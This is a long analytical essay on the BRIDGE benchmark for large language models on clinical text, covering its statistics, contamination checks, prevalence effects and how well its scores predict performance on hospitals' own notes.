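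NLI offers a fairer comparison, because the model also picks from a short list there and the metric is also accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6, which is close to its exam result. Guessing is easier in NLI, however, so the raw scores make the two look more alike than they are. If *s* is the score and *g* is the score expected from guessing, the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a model achieves is:

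$$\frac{s-g}{100-g}$$

This gives about 90% for the exam, which has four or five options per question, and 79% for BRIDGE's NLI tasks, where guessing would score 41.7. Wrong labels or the Russian translation could explain part of the remaining gap of roughly 11 points.

The classification score, 68.4, is further from the exam score, but the comparison is less fair. Some classification tasks are forecasts that even an excellent doctor would often get wrong, whereas an exam question is one its writers believe a good candidate can answer.

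The contrast does support the narrower conclusion that a model can answer nearly all the questions on a licensing exam and still fail to return the codes or findings that a dataset's annotators recorded. An exam score is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a model for that work. An abstract for the evaluation framework MedHELM, on Stanford Health Care's website, similarly states that near-perfect exam results do not adequately reflect the complexity and diversity of clinical practice.

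Stronger evidence of a real gap would come from using the same metric on matched material, as Alaa and colleagues did when they paired exam questions with progress notes. It would also help to compare all 95 models' exam scores with their BRIDGE scores. If the models ranked in nearly the same order on both, the exam would still be a good guide to which model to choose, despite the large difference in scores.

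### What would a good score be?

The score of 44.2 is better compared with what systems trained for each task can reach than with 100, which nobody should expect. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), compares large language models with such systems, which are much smaller models that earlier teams had fine-tuned on each of 12 datasets, mostly of research articles. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

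| Task | Metric | Fine-tuned small model | GPT-4, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of chemicals | F1 | 95.0 | 79.8 |
| Finding names of diseases | F1 | 90.9 | 63.9 |
| Classifying interactions between drugs | Macro F1 | 79.2 | 32.8 |
| Answering US licensing-exam questions | Accuracy | 42.0 | 76.5 |
| Summarizing research articles | ROUGE-L | 43.2 | 24.4 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | Mixed | 65.4 | 48.6 |

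The best specialized systems averaged 65 out of 100 on this mixture of metrics. (The paper's introduction gives 0.51 as the best average for a model without fine-tuning, but in its results table that figure belongs to a fine-tuned LLaMA 2.) Such systems could average higher or lower on BRIDGE, because its texts and tasks are different. The highest ROUGE-L score on any of the summarization and simplification datasets was 45. If that were also the practical limit for BRIDGE's ten free-text tasks, a model with perfect scores on all the other tasks would score 94 overall.

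The results also weaken the usual interpretation of the exam contrast. Judging by the exam questions, GPT-4 knew far more medicine than the small models, but it was much worse at classifying drug interactions than a small model that had learned from thousands of labelled examples how the annotators used their categories. An extraction score is therefore not a reliable measure of how much medicine a model knows.

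GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap may be much smaller for current models. Zhu and colleagues found that year that fine-tuned open models also beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on PromptCBLUE, a Chinese benchmark. Both results are useful mainly as evidence that models can learn the labels. If a small trained system gets 80 on a dataset and a large model gets 35, a hospital with enough labelled notes might do better to train its own system than to wait for the next large model.

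BRIDGE's official test sets allow comparison with earlier results on many of its tasks, but Wu and colleagues compare the 95 models only with each other. They could easily add a column with the best earlier result for each task, though some earlier teams used a different matching rule or more labels.

BRIDGE also has no human baseline, and Wu and colleagues list one as future work. In CBLUE, the trained non-experts reached 77.1 by majority vote, so a human average can also fall well short of 100. The fairest way to set a baseline for BRIDGE would be to give clinicians exactly what the models get, including the short prompt, and score their answers with the same script. If the clinicians scored 60, a model with 55 would be close to human performance on the benchmark, and many of the remaining errors would probably come from the prompts and references. The models' errors would be much more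 worrying if the clinicians scored 90.

### What the confidence interval covers

Each overall score has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 points either way. The interval for GPT-4o runs from 43.4 to 45.0 and overlaps with the one for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Wu and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which uses the existing data to estimate how much a result would change with a different sample.

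Suppose a task has 300 test items. A program draws 300 items at random, returning each one after drawing it, so some appear two or three times and about a third never appear. It calculates the score on this set and repeats the process 1,000 times. The interval runs from roughly the 25th-lowest score to the 25th-highest.

Wu and colleagues do not specify whether they drew test items or whole tasks, but the width of the interval points strongly to items. If every task had 300 items and the model got half of them right, the expected margin would be:

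$$1.96 \times \frac{50}{\sqrt{300 \times 87}} \approx 0.6$$

That is close to the published 0.8. Drawing whole tasks would have produced a far wider interval, because a model's scores vary widely from task to task.

The published interval therefore covers only the choice of notes. It does not allow for different tasks or wrong labels.

The significance tests also seem not to account for the models having answered the same items. For the 0.8-point gap between Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, the published *p*-value is 0.16, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large 16% of the time if the models were equally good. Treating the two scores as independent gives almost exactly that value. But a difficult note tends to lower both scores. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the *p*-value would fall to about 0.03. A paired test, which compares models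 item by item, would probably find more real differences than Wu and colleagues report.

### Would other tasks give the same order?

A hospital rarely wants to know how a model would do on more notes from the same datasets. It wants to know about its own tasks, which are different. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks depends on how widely the task scores vary, and the usual measure of that is the standard deviation, *s*. If the tasks were a random sample of all clinical text tasks, the margin for an average over *T* of them would be:

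$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For DeepSeek-R1, the differences between the eight task types alone produce a standard deviation of 21. Tasks of the same type also vary, so 27 is a reasonable guess for the total. With 87 tasks, that gives a margin of 5.7 points either way, about seven times the published one. A similar benchmark built from other datasets could easily give the model a score of 39 or 49.

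Even that margin applies only to an average over many tasks. With a standard deviation of 27, the likely score on a single new task ranges from about 0 to 97, so the overall score is almost useless for predicting how well a model would do on that task.

Comparing two models is more precise, because they face the same tasks. If coding is hard for both, it lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. The margin of error therefore depends on how much the gap between the models varies from task to task. Between Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o, the average gaps by task type alone have a standard deviation of 4.0, which gives a margin of at least 0.8 points. Gemini leads by 0.6 points, so a different choice of tasks could plausibly reverse the order. A five-point lead would be much safer, because even a standard deviation of 10 would give a margin of only 2.1 points.

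All these margins are too small because some tasks share a dataset. The 87 tasks come from 59 datasets, and if extra tasks from the same dataset added no new information, the margin of 5.7 would grow to 6.9. Six of the English tasks, for example, use the same diabetes records. If one model happened to handle those records better and scored 9 points higher than another on these tasks, that would add 0.6 points to its overall lead, which is the gap between first and second place.

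The calculations also assume that tasks were sampled at random, but Wu and colleagues included the tasks that were available. Clinical work for which no hospital has released data is therefore missing, and no formula can correct for its absence.

Rank numbers make small differences look larger. In the ranking without examples, the models from 12th to 30th place all scored between 39.1 and 41.0. The model in 30th place could move up 18 places by gaining less than two points, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily produce that gain. It is safer to treat those 19 models as one group and choose among them by price, privacy and results on the relevant task type.

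### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Wu and colleagues ran each model once per task with each style of prompt. Most models ran with settings that removed randomness, but the Qwen3 models ran with their developer's recommended settings, which involve some. A different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) could therefore have changed the Qwen3 models' answers.

The effect on an overall score is probably small. Suppose 5% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong from one run to the next, in either direction at random. With 300 items per task, the overall score would usually change by less than 0.3 points, because most of the switches would cancel out. They would not cancel out in an individual patient's record, since a hospital normally uses one answer per note.

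Rewording the prompts could matter more. Suppose rewording a typical task's prompt shifted the gap between two models' scores by about 5 points in a random direction. Rewording all 87 tasks separately could then shift the gap between their overall scores by about a point, enough to reorder the top three.

Some features of the wording would not average out across tasks. BRIDGE's zero-shot and few-shot prompts all tell the model not to explain its answer, and most extraction tasks use the same style of semicolon-separated list. A model that handles either feature badly loses points on many tasks. Adding five examples to the prompt moves Gemini-1.5-Pro from fifth place to first.

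Researchers could measure the effect of changing the prompts by testing the ten best models on four more versions of the prompt for each of 20 varied tasks. This would take 800 new experiments, compared with the 24,795 already in BRIDGE.

### Had the models already seen the test?

A model may score well because its training data contained the benchmark, a problem called contamination. Wu and colleagues checked for it with the continuation test mentioned earlier for MedNLI. This test cuts each text off after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens, and flags the text if the model reproduces the next five tokens at least three times.

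For the invented note, the model might be given "67F, SOB x3d, worse" and have to continue with "lying flat. PMH:". It could produce "lying flat" from medical knowledge, but it would be unlikely to reproduce the doctor's exact shorthand and punctuation three times unless it had been trained on the note.

Wu and colleagues report leakage results for the largest model in each family. Rates were generally low, with two exceptions. UltraMedical-70B could continue many items from HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of English online consultations, and MeLLaMA-70B could do the same for the 2018 n2c2 data on drugs and side effects. Neither exception would change the overall ranking much, because a 40-point gain from memorization on one task would raise a model's overall score by only 0.5 points.

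The test is good at catching word-for-word memory of how a text begins, but it can miss other kinds of exposure:

- It covers only the first 35 tokens. In the task with records of about 2,175 words, that is little more than 1% of the text.
- A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Training on a dataset may teach it the annotators' habits, which would raise its score on new items too.
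- A model may have seen the same content in another form, such as a translation or a paraphrase.
- A chat model may comment on the unfinished text instead of continuing it, which would look the same as not knowing it.

The test can also give false positives, because many notes open with standard headings that a model could continue correctly without having been trained on that particular note. And because the test uses only the input, it does not show whether the training data included the answers. A model trained on unannotated hospital notes might reproduce them perfectly without having been trained on any record of which phrases the annotators marked.

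The low scores are some evidence against serious contamination. If the leading models had memorized the answers to the Spanish coding tasks, for example, they probably would not have averaged less than 10 on normalization and coding. The risk is greater for tasks with high scores and public labels, where a few memorized answers would be hard to notice.

The risk of contamination may also grow with time. The project's repository, YLab-Open's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, releases the test inputs of the open datasets without their answers, to keep the leaderboard fair. But the datasets' creators often distribute the labels themselves, so a developer could include both in training, even by accident. A small set of newly annotated notes that never leaves the hospital would be a better safeguard. If a model did much worse on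 those than on similar public notes, contamination would be a likely reason.

### Which models, and from when?

The first leaderboard, in April 2025, had 54 models, and 21 more followed in June, according to *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, YLab-Open's page for a smaller leaderboard called BRIDGE-Open. The total reached 95 by late October, the number in the published results, and 107 by June 2026. BRIDGE-Open uses only the freely available datasets, so its averages are not comparable with the scores on all 87 tasks.

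Only five of the 95 models are proprietary: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini. Wu and colleagues could not include OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they had limited resources and could use only systems that met US rules on patient privacy. They also did not include any of Anthropic's Claude models. Their conclusion that open models can match proprietary ones therefore holds for those five, which did not include the strongest proprietary models available in 2025.

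The table shows how the best score without examples rose as developers released new models.

| Release date | Model that set a new best score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama-2-70B | 25.2 |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 |
| June 2024 | Gemma-2-27B | 38.2 |
| July 2024 | Llama-3.1-70B | 39.1 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 44.2 |
| May 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.8 |

The best score rose by 19 points in about a year, then by only 0.6 points in the 13 months before the newest model in the study came out. Smaller models kept improving during that time. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B, released in August 2025, scored 40.0, slightly more than Llama-3.1-70B, which came out a year earlier and has over 17 times as many parameters.

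The missing proprietary models could explain the slowdown at the top. Or the best models may have already reached the highest scores that the prompts and metrics allow without examples. Even a more capable model can only guess at an annotation rule missing from the prompt, and it can match one doctor's wording only by luck. The results with five examples only partly fit the second explanation. They are much higher, as expected, but the best, 55.5, also belongs to an older model, Gemini-1.5-Pro from September 2024.

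By December 2026, the newest model in the published results was 15 months old, so neither 44.8 nor 55.5 is a reliable guide to what current models can do. Testing the strongest current models on the same 87 tasks would help to explain the slowdown. If they scored 70 without examples, the slowdown was mostly due to the limitations of earlier models. If they also scored near 45, the prompts, labels and metrics would be the more likely cause, and the benchmark would no longer be much use for distinguishing the best models.

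## Do benchmark scores predict how a model performs in a hospital?

A hospital that picks a model from BRIDGE's leaderboard assumes that a higher score means better results on its own notes. If that is true, the benchmark has predictive validity, a form of criterion validity in which test scores are compared with real-world results measured later. Psychologists check a depression questionnaire by following people up to see whether high scorers have more depressive episodes. The equivalent for BRIDGE would be to test whether models with higher scores perform better when hospitals use them.

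### What would count as evidence

The most direct study would run perhaps 20 models with known BRIDGE scores on a task a hospital needs done, such as listing current drugs from its discharge summaries. Clinicians there would label the notes, and the researchers would compare the models' ranking on this task with their BRIDGE ranking. Several hospitals would have to repeat this with several tasks, because two rankings can match by luck.

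A study of whether benchmark scores predict hospital performance should also compare models that are close in quality. Almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one, so a study that includes both will find a high correlation even if the benchmark doesn't help a hospital choose among the models it would seriously consider.

Benchmark scores can also predict which models will do better than others in a hospital without predicting how well any of them will do. A hospital needs to know both, because even the best model may not be good enough.

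Searches of PubMed and preprints up to December 2026 found no study that compares BRIDGE's ranking of models with how those models perform in a hospital. The closest evidence comes from studies that tested some of the same models on hospital notes for other reasons.

### Seven models on American notes

In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on 380 notes, 180 from the NIH's own hospital and 200 from MIMIC, the Boston database. For each note, they asked every model whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. A medical student had labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident the Boston ones, with a senior radiologist supervising both.

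Seven of the models also have BRIDGE scores. The table shows each model's overall BRIDGE score without solved examples and its F1 score on the 29 conditions.

| Model | BRIDGE score | F1 on the 380 notes | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 70.7 | 68.8–72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6 | 67.9 | 65.8–69.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.9 | 72.5 | 70.9–74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.1 | 71.2 | 69.7–72.8 |
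| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 63.4 | 61.5–65.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 25.2 | 54.3 | 51.8–56.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.7 | 32.8 | 31.1–34.4 |

The two rankings agree on 17 of the 21 possible pairs of models, and their rank correlation is 0.71. All four disagreements are among the four strongest models. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B rank above both of the larger Llama 3 models on BRIDGE but below both in Mukherjee and colleagues' results. Some of those differences could be due to chance, but Qwen2.5-72B was 1.7 points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B on BRIDGE and 4.6 points behind it on the notes, where their intervals do not overlap.

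BRIDGE's overall score separated the weak models from the strong ones but predicted the order of the strong ones poorly. This is only a rough check, because with seven models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to above 0.9. The Boston notes come from the same hospital as ten of BRIDGE's tasks, which may make the rankings agree more than they would elsewhere. Labelling conditions is also only one kind of work, and BRIDGE's classification scores might predict it better than the overall score does.

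Scores also depend on how unusable answers are handled. Mukherjee and colleagues had another model turn each free-text reply into a yes or no, so formatting affected scores much less than in BRIDGE. They dropped the replies that remained unusable, including 31% of Llama-2-70B's. When they counted those replies as errors instead, Llama-2-70B's F1 fell from 54.3 to 22.5, which would put it last of the seven models.

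Two models with nearly the same F1 can also suit different jobs. GPT-4 had an F1 of 70.3, with a recall of 60.9% and a precision of 83.1%. Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 of 71.2, with a recall of 78.5% and a precision of 65.1%. A researcher looking for every possible trial participant would prefer the Llama model, which missed about 22 of every 100 recorded conditions, compared with 39 for GPT-4. A hospital that adds diagnoses to charts automatically might prefer GPT-4, because about 17 of every 100 conditions it reported were wrong, compared with 35 for the Llama model.

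### The same models in Calgary

Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, ran a similar test in Canada with many more patients. Reviewers had already read the charts of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital between 2017 and 2022 and recorded their other illnesses. Martin and colleagues had open models try to reproduce the reviewers' findings from the notes.

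They report sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and positive predictive value (PPV), which is another name for precision. Two of their models also appear in the NIH study:

| Model | Recall, NIH study | Recall, Calgary | Precision, NIH study | Precision, Calgary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 97% | 43% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67% | 96% | 75% | 70% |

In both places, the larger model was far more precise and the smaller one produced too many false positives. In Calgary, six of every ten conditions that Llama-3.2-3B reported were wrong. But Llama-3-70B missed a third of the recorded conditions in the American notes and only 4% in Calgary. The notes themselves may not be the reason, because the conditions, prompts, labelling and method of averaging may all have differed. Still, a forecast of the model's recall in Calgary based on the American result would have been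 almost 30 points too low.

A third model, Phi-4, had a sensitivity of 81% and a PPV of 77%. Martin and colleagues also report that results varied considerably between conditions and that each model had its own quirks.

### Why prevalence changes what an alert means

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have a condition. Suppose a model reads notes to find patients with heart failure. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95 of every 100 patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90 of every 100 other patients unflagged. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 patients in a cardiology clinic, where 30% have heart failure, and 1,000 patients in another clinic, where 2% do.

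| | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with heart failure | 300 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 285 | 19 |
| Patients without heart failure | 700 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 98 |
| PPV | 285 of 355 (80%) | 19 of 117 (16%) |

The model is equally good at reading notes in both clinics. In the first, four out of five alerts are right, while in the second, five out of six are wrong, because there are so many more healthy patients to flag by mistake. In general:

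$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Such differences are common. In the NIH study, heart failure appeared in 14.5% of the Boston notes but only 2.2% of those from the NIH's hospital. The model in the example would have a PPV of about 62% on the Boston notes and 18% on the NIH notes. Some important events are rare everywhere. According to *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, only 1–2% of patients sent home from an emergency department come back and need admission.

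Prevalence can even change which model looks better. A more cautious model, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%, would have an F1 of 0.85 at 30% prevalence, slightly below the first model's 0.87. At 2% prevalence, its F1 would be 0.67, compared with 0.28 for the first model. A benchmark with many positive cases would therefore rank the first model higher, even though the second would give much better results in a hospital looking for a rare condition.

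Complications of diabetes, for example, are probably much more common in BRIDGE's diabetes records than among a hospital's patients in general. A hospital could put its own prevalence into the formula if a benchmark published sensitivity and specificity for each yes/no task, but not if it published only accuracy or F1. The result would still be approximate, because a model may also perform less well on another hospital's notes.

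### Moving to new records

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, measured how much worse models read another hospital's notes. They fine-tuned four small medical models on public American data, including the 2010 i2b2 records that BRIDGE also uses. They then tested them on the public test set and on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital, where clinicians had labelled 200 notes. GPT-3.5 did the same tasks without fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores for finding problems, treatments and tests:

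| Model | Public American notes | Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes, after training on local ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | Not tested |

The four fine-tuned models scored 15 to 26 points lower on records from Pakistan and recovered most of the loss after training on local notes. GPT-3.5 went from last place on the public benchmark to first on the Pakistani records, so a hospital there that chose by the public score would have rejected the model that did best on its own records.

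That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-3.5's recall is identical to its accuracy in every test, while the other models' recall and accuracy differ. Recall always equals accuracy when it is averaged over all labels in proportion to how common they are, so Hasheminasab and colleagues probably calculated GPT-3.5's scores differently. The four fine-tuned models also had an advantage on the public test that no model in BRIDGE is meant to have, since they had trained on records from the same collection. The large drop in those four models' scores is firmer evidence than the reversal. But all five models are old, and a current model's score might drop much less.

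A model that scores well on one task can score poorly on another, even within the same hospital. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* evaluates six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French records from Lausanne, without giving them solved examples. In the easiest task, the researchers hid two sentences in a discharge letter, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", and asked what colour the dinosaur was. Llama-3.1-8B did best, with an F1 of 99.8%. It also scored highest at summarizing discharge letters, but that score was poor.

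But it came fifth of the six at finding the side effects of cancer immunotherapy, where the best model, Phi-4, had an F1 of only 0.35. The rank correlation between the six models' results on the dinosaur test and the side-effects task is about zero. At removing names, dates and other identifying details, the best of the six scored 0.34, while a much smaller model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 0.94.

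The rankings of newer models also vary by task. In *CardioBench* (2026), which uses real cardiology data, GPT-5.4 ranked first in six of 13 tasks and in the top three in 11. Qwen 3.6 27B led four tasks, Grok 4.3 led two and Gemini 3.5 Flash led one. GPT-5.4 was a good general choice, but Gemini 3.5 Flash would have been better for a clinic that wanted help with cardiovascular risk scoring.

### Do other benchmarks predict more?

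The study by Alaa and colleagues that matched exam questions with real progress notes comes closest to a proper test of prediction, although its benchmark was MedQA. It tested seven models. The first three columns of figures below come from the study's results, and the last is calculated from those three, assuming every question had its intended ten matching cases.

| Model | Exam questions right | Real cases right | Real cases right when the exam answer was right | Real cases right when the exam answer was wrong |
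|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The exam was useless for choosing a model here. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, and Llama 3, which came second from last on the exam, did best on the real cases.

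The last two columns suggest that the exam was a better guide to performance on individual topics. For five of the seven models, accuracy on the matching cases was at least 17 points higher when the exam answer was right than when it was wrong, though GPT-4 did hardly any better. Biomerge was more than twice as likely to get a drug or diagnosis right in a real note if it had answered the exam question about it correctly. The exam therefore measured some relevant knowledge, but other differences between the models, such as GPT-4's frequent failure to answer on real notes, had more effect on their final order.

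Benchmarks also agree only partly on how models rank. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) compares models' ranking by accuracy on one medical test with their rankings on several others. MedHELM's ranking put 13 of 15 pairs of models in the same order as that test. The ranking from ACI Bench, which tests generated clinical text, matched on only about two-thirds of the pairs, and half would match by chance. If two benchmarks rank the same models differently, at least one must be a poor guide to any particular job.

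The most favourable result comes from *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), which compared evaluators' ratings of six models' clinical reasoning with the models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of real clinical cases. A smooth curve fitted to the six points had an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, a flexible curve can fit six points closely even when the underlying relationship is much weaker. The ratings are also opinions about the models' reasoning, so they do not show that a higher-rated model would help more patients.

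### When people use the model

The evaluations described so far test models working alone. In many hospitals, a clinician or patient will read the model's answer and decide what to do with it, which can change the result considerably.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

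| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Users often left out important symptoms, and Bean and colleagues found that 16 of the 30 conversations they examined closely did this in the first message. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. Users also often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

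The team also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this result. They scored the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o did not predict the result much better. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did badly in different situations than real people did.

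*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used these results to estimate how much a better benchmark could have shown. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when doctors had written the descriptions. This fell to 83% when members of the public described the case in a single message and to 64% in a full conversation. A benchmark built from real conversations could have detected that 31-point loss. The remaining 30 points, from 64% to 34%, came from what people did with the advice, which no test of the model's answers alone can measure. The split is approximate, partly because the size of each loss depends on the order in which the causes are considered.

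A strong model does not guarantee that doctors will benefit from using it. Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through difficult diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

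In a second trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

The largest of these trials took place in ordinary clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to work with or without a model built into the record system. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and staff, the odds of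 failure were 23% lower with the model, but the result was also compatible with no effect.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when the officer had used the model. They also reviewed 1,000 cases where the model had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated 92% of its outputs safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered the officers' decision to follow or reject the advice justified in 28%. A benchmark could have shown that the model's advice was usually good, but it could not have shown that officers would often respond to it badly.

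These trials are most relevant to BRIDGE's consultation tasks and to any use where a person acts on the answer. They are less relevant when the output goes straight into a research database. There, the main question is whether the model reads the hospital's notes correctly, which can be checked on a labelled sample of those notes.

### How much should a benchmark have to prove?

Wu and colleagues write that BRIDGE scores "do not fully equate to LLM performance on specific clinical applications". They describe the benchmark as a starting point for "model selection and filtering" and say a hospital should use it to choose a few candidates before paying for a thorough local evaluation. They accept that the riskiest uses need clinical trials but argue that trials are too slow and expensive to cover every use when new models appear every few weeks.

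Alaa and colleagues want evidence that a benchmark is valid before anyone uses it to rank models. They propose that hospitals compare public benchmarks with their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Benchmarks could then compete on how many hospitals had validated them. A hospital with suitable records could instead test models on those records directly. Alaa and colleagues still see a use for public benchmarks, because most researchers have no access to such records and public benchmarks are the easiest way to test new models and reproduce results.

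Few benchmark builders have met this standard. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria, including whether scores correlate with real clinical performance. It found formal validation to be rare and rated only 38% of the benchmarks as using highly realistic scenarios. A language model made the first judgments and three researchers corrected them, so the exact percentages are open to dispute.

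Raman and colleagues think that even perfect validation against records would not be enough when people use the model's answers. They want builders to list the assumptions behind each benchmark, such as whether the input is complete and whether the model's answer is the final decision. A hospital could then check which assumptions hold in its wards, first with real conversations and then with a trial.

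Wu and colleagues also want a human baseline for BRIDGE, so that models can be compared with people. A model that misses 10% of drug allergies could still be an improvement if the staff who currently do the job miss 15%. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases written in Kenya. Physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial also tested doctors and the model together, which is how many hospitals would use it.

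These positions are mostly compatible because they apply to different decisions. The evidence supports using BRIDGE as a loose filter. In the comparison with the NIH study, BRIDGE correctly placed the three weakest of the seven models at the bottom. But a hospital that considered only BRIDGE's top ten would have excluded Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, the two that did best on the American notes.

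A strict filter is also less necessary than Wu and colleagues suggest, because much of the work in a local test is labelling the notes. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 points, a hospital needs around 100 patients with the condition, which means labelling about 330 notes at 30% prevalence and 5,000 at 2%. It needs the same number of notes whether it tests three models or 30. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, ran all 46 of their models on the same 380 notes. Once it has labelled the notes, a hospital can therefore try many of the models it is allowed to use, including some that rank well below the leaders.

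## Which dangerous errors do the scores miss, and what other tests find them?

A test that counts every error the same can hide dangerous ones, even if it uses a hospital's own notes. Suppose the woman with heart failure goes home on five drugs. Model A leaves only vitamin D off its list, while Model B leaves off only apixaban, the anticoagulant that lowers her risk of a stroke. Both list the other four drugs and add no wrong entries, so both have a precision of 1.0, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89.

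A severity-weighted score gives each drug a weight, *w*, for the harm that leaving it out could do:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{sum of } w \text{ for the drugs found}}{\text{sum of } w \text{ for all the drugs in the reference}}$$

| Drug | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | 10 | Found | Missed |
| Furosemide | 6 | Found | Found |
| Metformin | 4 | Found | Found |
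| Bisoprolol | 4 | Found | Found |
| Vitamin D | 1 | Missed | Found |
| Weighted recall | | 24/25 = 0.96 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Weighted F1 | | 0.98 | 0.75 |

### Choosing the weights

There is no standard set of these weights, so clinicians would have to choose them by judging how badly an omission could hurt the patient, how likely that harm is, and whether anyone would notice in time. The weights depend on how the hospital uses the medication list. A missing anticoagulant is less dangerous if a pharmacist phones every patient after discharge than if the list goes straight to the family doctor. The weights can also depend on the patient. Most people can miss a folic acid tablet without harm, but someone taking methotrexate needs it to limit the side effects.

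Entries that a model wrongly adds need weights too. If a model lists lisinopril as current, the harm depends on what lisinopril could do to this woman, but the reference list has no lisinopril entry to supply a weight.

In the example, Model A wins under any weights that put apixaban above vitamin D, but other rankings are more sensitive to the weights. A Model C that missed furosemide, metformin and vitamin D would lose 11 points, one more than Model B. If the clinicians had given furosemide a 4 instead of a 6, Model C would lose only 9 and rank above Model B. A benchmark builder should therefore have several clinicians set the weights independently and publish the ranking under each set.

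A weighted average can still bury one terrible error under thousands of correct entries, so it makes sense to count severe errors separately as well. Small tests are bad at this. If a model makes no severe error in *n* notes, the 95% upper limit for its true rate, *p*, comes from:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

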